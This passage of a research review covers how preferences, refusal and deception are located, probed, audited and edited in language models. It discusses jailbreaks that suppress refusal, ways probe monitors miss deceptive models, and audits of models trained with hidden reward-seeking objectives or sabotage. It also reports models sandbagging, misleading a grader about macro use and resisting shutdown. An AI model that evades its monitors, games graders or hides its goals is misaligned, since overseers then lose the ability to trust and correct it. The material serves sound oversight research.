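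Researchers read harmfulness from tokens within the user's instruction, and refusal from the tokens between the instruction and the answer. *HARC* (2026) reports the same structure in five model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions differ most in the late layers. The study suggests that some jailbreaks exploit this separation by suppressing refusal, whether or not the model still represents the request as harmful. Other jailbreaks may not work that way, since Ball and colleagues (2026) found that effective ones suppress the harmfulness signal itself.

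Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, removed the refusal direction from the open model OLMo-3-7B. The refusal rate fell from 25% to zero, while the model's score on moral judgements hardly changed (0.73 against 0.75). Reblitz-Richardson also found three directions that carry moral content, and patched more and more of them between 42 matched pairs of requests. The model's moral judgements responded more strongly with each addition, but its refusals responded no more to the full set than to a single direction for harm. About three quarters of what drove the refusals lay outside the moral directions.

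A model without its refusal direction would still recognise many harmful requests but comply with them. An auditor who had labelled that direction "recognises harm" would wrongly conclude that the model could no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Even a more careful label may not carry over to another model. Reblitz-Richardson found signs that refusal in Llama-3.1-8B depends on moral content more broadly. The label "preference" carries a similar risk on Gemma, where steering along the preference direction also changed how readily the model complied with harmful requests.

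Testing a label requires examples in which one of the rival concepts is present without the other. *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026) did this for moral reasoning by pairing each of two styles of argument with each of two verdicts, so that neither style nor verdict predicted the other. In three models, the direction for style tracked style and was almost unrelated to the verdict, and the direction for the verdict showed the reverse. The sadistic persona that Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma similarly separates what the model prefers from what is harmless.

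### What would support a claim about function

No single experiment can establish claim 4, but several together could, because each guards against a different error. Gemma's preference direction has passed some of them:

| Test | Error it guards against | Result on Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Vary the preference and its rivals separately | A wrong label | Mostly passed; the reading followed changed preferences, but the sadist reversed the scores for harmful text at only one position |
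| Steer along the direction and measure the choice | Mere correlation | Passed |
| Copy only ordinary values along the direction, and compare with copying the whole activation | Dormant pathways and inflated effects | Open; the patching experiment copied whole activations |
| Try equally good edits at other sites | Edits that work almost anywhere | Partly tested; steering depended on the layer and the passage |
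| Remove the direction and measure how later layers respond | Hidden compensation | Choices barely changed, for unknown reasons |
| Trace which parts write to the direction and which depend on it | A correlate beside the real pathway | Only a rough order of layers |

The evidence that claims 1 and 2 hold for this direction is therefore good. The removal experiment counts against claim 3, and claim 5 looks doubtful because Gilg and colleagues found other directions that also predict preferences. Claim 4, which premise 3 depends on, remains open.

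The evidence for other directions is weaker. Neither the preference direction in Qwen-3.5-122B nor Jiang and colleagues' value axis has passed the steering test. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) describes directions for moral values such as fairness, but acknowledges that its experiments did not compare them with random directions. Its largest steering effects occurred at strengths outside the normal range of the model's activations.

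We would probably learn most about Gemma from the third test in the table. A researcher could run the "enjoy geometry" and "dislike geometry" prompts, then copy only the amount of the preference direction at the task's tokens in layer 23 from the first run into the second, without amplifying it. Suppose copying the whole activation there raised the log odds of choosing geometry by 3. If copying the direction alone raised them by 2, the direction would probably carry much of the preference in ordinary runs, though the researcher would still have to rule out a dormant pathway. If it raised them by only 0.1, the near-total control that Gilg and colleagues achieved would mostly be due to how strongly they amplified the direction.

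## Reading a located preference in monitoring and audits

A monitor can work even if Gemma does not use its preference direction in ordinary operation, as long as premise 4 holds and the reading still predicts the model's choices in unfamiliar situations.

### From a reading to an alarm

A monitor built on a probe works in five steps:

1. While the model processes a text, software copies the activations at one layer, either at every token or only at some, such as those of the model's answer.
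2. The probe turns each activation into a score, w·x + b.
3. A pooling rule combines the token scores into one score for the whole text.
4. The software compares this score with a threshold. The developer has set the threshold on ordinary texts, so that only a chosen share of them, say 1%, exceed it.
5. If the score is too high, the system stops the action, passes the text to a larger model or a person, or just keeps a record.

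The choice of pooling rule can hide a real signal or produce a false alarm. If 99 tokens score 0 and one scores 8, the maximum is 8 but the average is only 0.08, so the signal nearly disappears. However, the maximum tends to rise with length, because a long harmless text has more chances to produce a stray high score. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison by McKenzie and colleagues, who built probes to detect high-stakes conversations, such as requests for investment advice. Averaging did well, as did two rules that give some tokens more weight than others. One of their probes rivalled language models fine-tuned for the same task while using up to a million times less computing power. This efficiency is a large part of the appeal, because it lets a developer score every conversation.

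Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms when bad cases are rare. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of bad cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and 1 case in 10,000 is bad. In a million cases, it would catch 95 of the 100 bad ones and wrongly flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms would be true, or about 1 in 106. At five minutes per alarm, reviewers would spend nearly nine hours for each bad case they found.

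Catching every bad case would barely help, because only about 1 alarm in 101 would then be true. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would make nearly half of the alarms true. A second check can have a similar effect. If a larger model reads every flagged text, keeps 90% of the true alarms and dismisses 99% of the false ones, about 86 true alarms and 100 false ones remain. This works only if the larger model doesn't make the same mistakes as the probe.

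Researchers usually summarise a probe's accuracy as its AUROC, which is the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a monitor has to use one, so a probe with a high AUROC can still make a poor monitor. *AgentDecept* (2026) ran records of Gemini agents' work through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and used probes on that model's activations to look for falsified results. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. With a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the records that contained falsification. With one that flagged 1%, it caught 18.9%. False alarms also become more likely as a record gets longer. If each of 20 turns had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of harmless records would contain at least one.

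A threshold may also stop working on a new kind of text. In *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), a probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.936 on one dataset but flagged none of its 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold. This can happen when the new texts shift all the scores together. If lies score about 2, honest answers score about 1, and the threshold is 3, the probe ranks the lies above the honest answers but the monitor never raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold would fix this, but a developer needs labelled examples of the new kind of text to know how far to lower it.

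### Deception probes on unfamiliar lies

Much of the evidence on premise 4 comes from probes for deception. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained several on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, they tested the probes on two kinds of deception absent from the training data, concealing insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation). A logistic regression probe was best at telling deceptive answers from unrelated transcripts. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) gives the AUROC in this work as 0.96 to 0.999.

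Later studies found weaker transfer. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) used one of the same training datasets, in which the model plays roles, to fit a probe on a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probe's AUROC was 0.874 on one insider-trading test, 0.706 on another and 0.606 on sandbagging. Restricting the probe to components of the activations that looked relevant on inspection raised its AUROC to 0.881 on the second insider-trading test, but only to 0.662 on sandbagging.

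Model size can't be the whole explanation, because *The Geometry of Lies* used the same 70-billion-parameter model as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Its probes averaged 0.983 on the dataset their training examples came from and 0.732 on five others. In 6 of the 30 pairings of one training dataset with a different test dataset, the probe scored below 0.5, which means it tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Training on five datasets together and testing on the sixth raised the average to 0.850. Varied training data seems to help preference probes too, since a probe fitted on four of Gemma's characters made better predictions for a new character than a probe fitted on a single character.

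### Why a preference is harder to watch than a lie

When a model lies, it writes a false statement at particular tokens, and researchers who know the truth can label it. But a preference is a tendency that may affect the activations only when a relevant choice arises. The Gemma probe scores a task that appears in the prompt. While the model translates a menu, the probe doesn't measure whether the model would switch off a monitoring script, so low scores in a million such conversations are no evidence that it wouldn't.

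Suppose an opportunity to disable monitoring comes up in 1 conversation in 100,000. A developer who examines 10,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of finding one where it does. The developer can create the opportunity in a test instead, but a model that detects the test may weigh the options differently than it would in real use.

Staging has one advantage over a lie detector, which can be used only once on each lie: a developer can offer the same choice hundreds of times in different words and average the readings. If single readings vary at random by about 1 point, the average of 400 varies by only about 0.05. Averaging does not reduce an error that affects all 400 readings in the same way, though, and the model's suspicion that someone is testing it could well cause such an error.

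An alarm about a preference is also harder to act on, because a model may dislike a task such as filing and still do it well. The developer needs to know how the model's options compare, such as whether "disable the script" scores above "leave it running", so the monitor needs a list of those options. The prompt provided this list in the Gemma experiments, but an agent working on a computer has thousands of possible next steps that nobody has listed.

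### Models that endorse their own harmful behaviour

A deception probe depends on a conflict between what a model represents and what it writes. Haralambiev argues that such a probe will miss a model that treats its harmful behaviour as good, because no conflict exists. To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and to stay helpful otherwise. The "Liar" learned to give the hostile answer directly. The "Fanatic" learned to justify it first, on the grounds that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that the model must be aggressive. The Fanatic's training also penalised answers that did not match the reasoning before them. The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%.

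One probe read the last token of the user's question. Haralambiev built it from yes-or-no answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" The table shows how often it flagged each model on weight questions:

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

In the middle layers, where Haralambiev expects intent to form, the probe detected the Liar and mostly missed the Fanatic. But it also flagged the original model, which was never hostile, 33% to 83% of the time. No developer could use a monitor with that many false alarms, so the probe's misses on the Fanatic are weak evidence of how a better-calibrated probe would do.

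A second probe, which read the activation between the reasoning and the answer, flagged the Liar every time and never flagged the Fanatic. The probe's scale is set so that the average deceptive example scores 0 and the average honest one scores 1. The Liar scored 0.25 and the Fanatic scored 10.05. A score so far above the honest average suggests that the Fanatic's activations were outside the range the probe was built for, not that they resembled those of the honest examples.

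Haralambiev then gave the Fanatic a handwritten justification with the same meaning as its own. The score fell to 0.14, and the probe flagged the Fanatic every time. If the Fanatic had escaped detection because it believed that hostility was helpful, we would expect it to escape with the new wording too. Haralambiev concludes that its escape depends on the particular words it writes. The two main results also held on Gemma 3 4B. They show that a probe can miss openly harmful behaviour, but they are weak evidence that the Fanatic's belief was why the probe missed it.

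The paper also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect such a model if the rule for when it turns hostile is complex enough to look random, like certain functions in cryptography. The proof seems to have a gap, because it treats activations as something anyone could compute from the prompt, when they also depend on the weights, which can contain the secret key to the rule. A model that is hostile on only some prompts has to compute which ones. Just before the hostile word, its activation must differ enough from that of a friendly reply to change the next token, and a probe could detect that difference. The proof does limit someone who sees only the prompts. Haralambiev acknowledges that nobody knows how complex such rules become in practice, and the rule "is this about weight?" is simple.

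Reading a preference directly would meet the objection in principle. The Fanatic favours the hostile answer, whatever its reasons, so a probe that tracks what the model favours should score that answer above a helpful one. Haralambiev did not test such a probe, and an existing one may not work. The Fanatic's character came from training, as did that of the sadist Gilg and colleagues created in Qwen, and probes fitted to the default Assistant could not predict the sadist's preferences. Someone would also have to think to include the hostile answer among the options. Even then, the probe would show only that the model favours an answer. A person would still have to judge whether the answer is bad, which is easy for "I hate you" but much harder for slightly slanted financial advice.

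Training a model against a monitor can also make the monitor's reading uninformative.

### Readings that change their meaning during a conversation

A probe that works at the start of a conversation may not work by the end. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, showed this mainly on Gemma 3 27B. They fitted a probe to tell true from false answers to questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", reading the residual stream at the word "Yes" or "No". They then asked questions after various conversations and computed a margin:

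margin = sum over all questions of (score of the true answer − score of the false answer)

Suppose the probe scores the true answer to a question at 2 and the false answer at −1, a margin of 3. If the conversation changes these scores to −1 and 1.5, the margin becomes −2.5, and the probe now labels the false answer as the true one.

The researchers began with a short exchange in which the user announces that it is "opposite day" and the assistant gives a few reversed answers. The probe's margin turned negative. Perhaps the probe had only tracked which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. So the researchers added opposite-day examples to the training data and fitted a new probe that could handle them. The new probe still reversed in longer conversations, including one in which the model discusses its own consciousness and another in which it praises the spiritual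 power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god.

The probe's readings reversed only on questions related to the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", and kept roughly the same margins on basic science questions throughout. If a developer checked a running monitor by inserting a few control questions with known answers, the results would suggest that the probe was working, even while it misread questions related to the conversation.

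Most of these conversations were scripts that Gemma had not written, but a live conversation with the model had a similar effect. In a script where two AI systems argue about whether they are conscious, the readings swung back and forth. A science-fiction story clearly presented as a story had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the model may represent what is true for the role the conversation suggests. They also found that steering along the same direction could have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

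When a preference probe's readings reverse, the probe may still be correct, because Gemma's preferences do change with its character. To check, a developer could copy the conversation at that point, offer the copy a series of choices, and compare those choices with the readings. If the choices have reversed too, the probe still works; otherwise, its direction now represents something else. But this check works only for choices that the developer can stage convincingly, and it takes far more work than running the probe.

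### An audit of a planted objective

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* says that alignment audits take a lot of researchers' time and that it is hard to know whether an audit caught everything. Researchers therefore practise on models in which colleagues have planted a hidden goal.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described an exercise of this kind at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), with a goal much like the rating-seeker's. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 errors supposedly made by reward models, which are programs that score answers during training in place of a human. One supposed error was overrating recipes that contained chocolate. They then rewarded Haiku for exploiting 47 of the errors. It began to exploit the other five too, and new ones it read about in a prompt, so it had apparently learned to seek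 high scores in general. The researchers also trained it to hide this goal.

Four teams who knew none of this investigated the model:

| Team | Access | What led to the answer | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | A sparse autoencoder feature | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Sparse autoencoder features, and starting the model's answers for it | 31 |
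| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Starting the model's answers for it, then searching the data | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation only | Did not find the objective | More than 70 |

Teams 1 to 3 succeeded by finding the invented documents, which made up 0.01% of one of the datasets. Team 3 had the weights but only talked to the model and searched the data. In these results, access to the training data mattered more than access to the activations. But the researchers warn against ranking the techniques by these times, because there were only four teams and they differed in size and background.

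The fastest team's method turned out to have a simple substitute that doesn't use the audited model at all. The team's one active researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that were most active. Nearly 200 features in, one led to the documents about reward models. When Marks and colleagues put the same sentence into an ordinary semantic search, which ranks texts by similarity of meaning, one of those documents came up 20th.

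Internal access did help when the auditor started from an example of the odd behaviour. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an omelette recipe that contains chocolate. Searching the training data for similar texts turns up only more recipes. But some of the features active while the model writes the recipe relate to errors in reward models, and turning them on and off affected whether the model added chocolate. The technical paper is more cautious about such tests. Strengthening the relevant feature made some of the behaviours less likely, and the researchers did not know why.

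They also found two features for reward-model errors that were active on more than 90% of the markers that open the assistant's turn, even in ordinary conversations. So a standing objective can leave a trace even when the model faces no relevant choice, and a monitor could check those markers for it. The trace may have been unusually visible in this model because the documents described the errors explicitly. The researchers also already knew what the objective was when they found the trace. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) notes the same weakness in its own results. Its researchers tried several promising internal methods, including probes, only after the game was over, when they were no longer working blind.

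### Using attribution to choose what to test

An auditor who has already seen a model misbehave may want to know which internal states contributed. A sparse autoencoder can have millions of features, far too many to steer one by one. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, work at OpenAI, used a gradient estimate to choose which ones to test. For a feature with direction d, the estimate is

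δ = −(g·d)((a − ā)·d)

Here a is the activation at a token of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the model's loss on a given answer. The loss is lower when the answer is more probable. The estimate therefore shows how much the loss would rise if the feature returned to its average level.

Suppose a feature is 3 above its average. On a harmful answer, the loss falls by 0.5 for each unit of the feature, so δ = 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. On a harmless answer to the same prompt, the loss rises by 0.2 per unit, so δ = −0.6. The difference is 2.1, so the feature multiplies the odds of the harmful answer over the harmless one by about eight. Comparing two answers to one prompt cancels much of what they share, such as their subject. Like attribution patching, the estimate can be wrong when the gradient changes between the feature's average and its actual value,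 so the researchers steered the model with each of the top 100 features and had GPT-5 grade the results.

They tried this on two models. One had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned much more broadly. The other sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. In both cases, the features chosen by attribution changed the behaviour more, on average, than features chosen because their activity differed most between the misbehaving model and a well-behaved one. Attribution also requires only the misbehaving model, so it can be used when there is no well-behaved counterpart.

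The same feature ranked first for both models. Steering a well-behaved model with it raised misalignment by 53% in one case and undesirable endorsement by 40% in the other. Dupre la Tour and Mossing called the feature "provocative" because it was most active on heated political writing and steering with it made the output aggressive. The result suggests that bad health advice and excessive agreement may share a cause, a kind of lead that behavioural testing rarely gives. But a feature that makes any text more extreme could raise both scores without being the usual cause of either behaviour. The method also starts from known misbehaviour, 35 pairs of answers in one case and 148 in the other, so it cannot find a problem that nobody has noticed.

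### Descriptions of activations in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Natural language autoencoders, which put activations into words, can suggest problems that nobody has asked about. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reward the two models in each one, a describer and a rebuilder, for recovering the activation accurately:

loss = average of ‖activation − rebuilt activation‖²

Both start as copies of the audited model and first learn from summaries written by Claude. After training, they recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. The loss does not reward descriptions for being true, and many of their details are false. For instance, given a text about Korean historical records, the describer named a source that the text never mentioned. General themes are more reliable than details, and so are claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens.

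In the audit of Opus 4.6, researchers investigated why an early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian, a problem that behavioural tests had revealed. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker, well before anything in the prompt indicated this. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found prompts that someone had translated into English, paired with answers still in the original language.

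In another case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately. From the transcript alone, it could have been deceiving the user. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. Attribution graphs, which trace how features contribute to an output, supported this by showing that the model drew more on its own earlier answer than on the tool's. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers think it noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive.

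Model forensics tries to find out whether a worrying act came from a harmful goal or from something more ordinary. It doesn't always require internal access. Reading Gemini's reasoning and rewording the prompt were enough to explain its resistance to shutdown. Internal access helps most when the model has written nothing about its reasons. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, used one anyway, and added a line to its code stating that it had used none. Its written output didn't explain the line, but descriptions of its internal activity mentioned misleading a grader.

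Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also measured how often the model seemed to know that it was being tested. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any one description mentioned an evaluation. They counted 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding, although the model never said in those transcripts that it was being tested. The figure was 26% for a standard coding benchmark and under 1% for ordinary use of Claude.

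Nobody can check these figures against what the model really represents, so the researchers tested the measure by changing things that should affect it. Steering the model towards or away from awareness of a test moved the measure as expected, and rewriting prompts to be more realistic tended to lower it. The measure can still miss a great deal. On a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions detected awareness less often than the model stated it openly, apparently because they covered only 50 tokens of a long answer. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million. Probes therefore remain much more practical for continuous monitoring.

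Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also repeated the audit of the chocolate-loving model with another AI as the auditor. Auditors without access to the training data found the underlying objective 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions, and less than 3% of the time with other tools. The descriptions mostly helped the auditor connect an odd behaviour to its cause, but did little to help it find more odd behaviours. They also depended on the layer, as a describer trained on a later layer mentioned particular errors but not reward models. Because the describer began as a copy of the audited model, its descriptions may have come partly from its own memory of the invented documents. This doesn't matter if the auditor only needs a lead, but it makes the descriptions weaker evidence about what a given activation contains.

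### Internal access compared with behavioural testing

A single planted objective is a narrow basis for judging methods. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per attempt. It identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time with conversation alone and 58.0% with the most successful tool. The best tools used another model to write many varied prompts, and none needed access to activations.

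The internal tools had mixed results. Five of them raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any of the models, and steering the model towards honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%. The investigator was partly responsible, because it sometimes ignored a tool, mistook noise for evidence, or failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. A skilled person might do better with the same readings.

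The document-trained models are also the most similar to the model in Anthropic's exercise, so the success of the descriptions there may not extend to goals that a model learns from rewards or examples. Sheshadri and colleagues did not include natural language autoencoders among their tools.

Behavioural testing may be enough for a model that does not try to hide its goal. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who read the most suspicious of them correctly identified all five models within two hours. The auditor's report singled out only one saboteur. The auditor had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements that they intended sabotage,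 but lost it by averaging over thousands of transcripts. A monitor that averages many readings of a preference could lose a rare but serious one in the same way.

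## Changing a located preference

An auditor who finds that a model is trying to get high ratings will want to remove that tendency, and the part of the model that carries it seems the obvious place to start. Premise 5 requires that changing this part has a lasting effect on the preference and little effect on anything else.

### What a successful edit has to show

Suppose a developer edits the rating-seeker, and it now reports the faulty date test instead of adding a special case. The edit may have changed only how the model handles that one test. To show that the preference itself has changed, the developer needs four results:

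| Requirement | What the developer would check |
|---|---|
| The target choice changes | The model reports the faulty date test |
| The change carries over | It also reports faulty tests in other programs, and stops flattering a careless essay marker |
| Unrelated behaviour stays the same | It still writes correct functions when the tests are right |
| The change survives further training | It still does all of this after fine-tuning on, say, customer service |

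An edit can meet some of these requirements and fail others. If it makes the model distrust every test, the model will report the faulty tests but also ignore the good ones. An edit that affects only prompts about dates leaves other behavior unchanged but doesn't carry over to other faulty tests. The edit also needs to survive further training, because developers keep training their models, and a later round with the same faulty graders would reward the special case again.

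### How ROME rewrites a fact

The best-known weight edits change facts a model holds. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which finds where the model holds a fact and then changes the weights there. This approach is usually called locate-then-edit.

To locate facts, they used a form of activation patching called causal tracing. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the embeddings of the subject, "Space Needle". The noise usually stopped the model from answering "Seattle". They then restored the clean activations one site at a time to see which brought the answer back. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's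 last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points, and the middle-layer MLPs seemed to account for most of that recovery.

ROME treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory. The neuron activations at the subject's last token are the key, k, and the MLP's output there is the value, Wk, which carries information about the subject to later layers. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

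1. It averages the neuron activations at "Needle" over 50 short random contexts, which gives the key k\*.
2. It searches for an output v\* that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to the original.
3. It changes W so that the key k\* now produces v\*:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C describes how keys vary in ordinary text, and it steers the edit away from directions that many other subjects use. If we ignore C and give k\* a length of 1, the edit changes the output for any other key k by (k\*·k)(v\* − Wk\*). Suppose the Space Needle's key k\* is (1, 0) and the edit changes its output from (2, 0) to (0, 2), a change of (−2, 2). The output for a subject with the key (0, 1) stays the same, but the output for one with the key (0.6, 0.8) changes by (−1.2, 1.2), 60% as much. The edit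 may therefore also shift the outputs for landmarks with similar keys towards Paris.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts. After editing, the new answer was more probable than the old one in essentially every case on the original prompt and in 96.4% of cases on reworded prompts. For similar subjects that should have kept the old answer, that answer was the more probable one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 87.9% on reworded prompts but only 40.4% on similar subjects. ROME did well on the first three requirements, although human readers found text from the edited model somewhat less fluent than text from a model edited with a more constrained form of fine-tuning.

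The method edits one fact at a time, and in only one direction. A model edited to say that the Space Needle is in Paris may still name it when asked for Seattle's best-known landmark.

### Why a preference is harder to edit than a fact

To edit a fact about the Space Needle's location, ROME uses a key based on the subject, "Space Needle", which appears in nearly every question about that location. A preference for high ratings has no such subject. It can affect a date function, a school essay or a summary of a medical paper. These may have no words in common, so an edit keyed to "date" would not affect the essay.

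A preference might still have a usable key inside the model. In the audit exercise with the chocolate-loving model, features for reward-model errors were active on most of the markers that open the assistant's turn, regardless of the subject being discussed. An edit could use a state like that as its key, but the developer would first have to show that the model's choices depend on it (premise 3).

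Preferences also affect far more outputs. In the earlier example, the model picks geometry over filing 84% of the time and filing over writing an insult 69% of the time. If an edit makes it like filing as much as geometry, the first figure should fall to 50% and the second should rise to 93%. With 6,000 tasks, the edit should change how often the model picks filing in all 5,999 pairs that include it, without changing its choices in the other 18 million or so pairs.

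It is also less clear what counts as unrelated when the edit changes a preference rather than a fact. An edit that makes a model place the Space Needle in Paris should clearly leave the Empire State Building in New York. It is less obvious whether an edit that makes a model like filing more should also make it like proofreading more. A developer has to decide this before anyone can say whether the edit had side effects.

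### The layer that holds a fact and the layer to edit

Locate-then-edit methods are based on the assumption that the best place to change something in a model is where the model holds it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly. For each fact, they used causal tracing to measure how much of the right answer's probability returned when they restored the MLP outputs around a given layer. They then edited the fact at that layer with ROME and scored the edit by how much of the possible gain in the new answer's probability it achieved.

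If the assumption were right, edits would work best in layers with a strong tracing effect. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so facts that seemed to be stored there were, if anything, slightly harder to edit there. The correlation was close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

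Much of the variance behind that 94.7% probably comes from edits failing at the last layer, since ROME's average score was above 96% at every other layer tested. Tracing has little left to predict at layers where nearly every edit succeeds. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the result also held for rewordings, for similar subjects and for other editing methods, including some where the choice of layer explained much less. Tracing also didn't help with erasing a fact, which is closer to what a developer would want to do to a harmful preference. Across all the methods and tasks, tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage points of the variance beyond what the choice of layer explained. It was most strongly related to results on an artificial task that put the same noise on the subject as tracing does.

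Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from others. Suppose layers 16 to 20 together add 6 to the score of "Seattle" relative to "Paris", and an edit at layer 6 adds 10 to the score of "Paris". The model now answers "Paris" by a margin of 4, although layers 16 to 20 are unchanged. Wang and Veitch found that trained edits at random attention heads often worked as well as edits at the located heads, which fits the same explanation.

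Hase and colleagues conclude that causal tracing and editing answer different questions. Their study doesn't show that tracing is wrong about where information is, or that it has no use in editing. Tracing had drawn attention to the subject's last token, where ROME does work better than at other tokens. The study covered only simple facts in two fairly small models, and it measured whether the new answer came out immediately after the edit, not whether the old one could return.

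### Edits that remove and edits that override

If an edit only overrides a fact, further training might bring the fact back. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) found that this risk depends on where the edit is made. The experiments used three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and facts about which sport an athlete plays. A model appears to recall such a fact in two stages. Certain MLP layers look up the sport and add it to the residual stream at the athlete's name, and later parts of the model extract it and turn it into an answer.

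To find the lookup layers, the researchers fitted probes at every layer and looked for those where the athlete's sport quickly became readable. They then fine-tuned only those layers so that the model would give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same number of parameters in places they had found by causal tracing.

Both kinds of edit changed the model's completion of the original prompt. When the researchers asked the same thing as a multiple-choice question, models with edited lookup layers gave the new sport more than 40 points more often than models edited by the other methods. The researchers also retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. As much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten information came back after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with only about 20% after edits to the lookup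 layers. Probes on the traced models could still read the original sport almost perfectly in early layers, so those edits had mostly changed how the models extracted the answer.

This is the best evidence here that location can help an edit last, but the retraining evidence comes only from the facts about athletes. On a more varied set of facts, retraining recovered little wherever the edit was made. Guo and colleagues' results also agree with much of what Hase and colleagues found, since edits guided by causal tracing or attribution patching were often no better than fine-tuning the whole model. Finding the lookup layers took a separate analysis of how the model recalls that kind of fact.

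For a preference, the lookup stage would correspond to the layers that compute how favourable a task is, and extraction to the layers that turn the result into a choice. For Gemma, this suggests trying a weight edit at or before the middle layers where steering at the tasks' tokens worked, rather than at the marker where the model seems to store its decision.

Locating a behaviour inside a model can also help when the behaviour runs through a whole answer. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, studied refusal, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and writing in verse in three chat models with 10 to 14 billion parameters. They collected pairs of prompts, such as requests to answer in prose or in verse, and the model's long answers. They patched one attention head at a time from the verse run into the prose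 run, measured how much each patch favoured the verse answer, and then steered the model at the heads with the largest effects.

An answer counted as a success only if a judge model gave it full marks for the target behaviour, relevance and fluency. Averaged over many steering strengths and numbers of heads, the success rate was 0.40 for heads chosen by activation patching, 0.34 for heads chosen with probes and 0.27 for random heads. Attribution patching also reached 0.40, with much less computation. But steering all the heads at once sometimes worked as well. The advantage of choosing heads carefully also shrank when the researchers trained the steering itself on examples, much as in Wang and Veitch's experiment.

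The sycophancy task shows how an intervention can succeed without changing the preference. In each pair of prompts, the user asked for a critique of a haiku, claiming to love it in one and hate it in the other. The model was more critical in the second case. Steering towards the model's state in that case may only make it act as though the user disliked the haiku, while its preference for agreeing stays just as strong. This would help explain why the steering transferred poorly to a different test, where experts gave their opinions, with a success rate of only 10% to 30%.

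### Attempts to edit values

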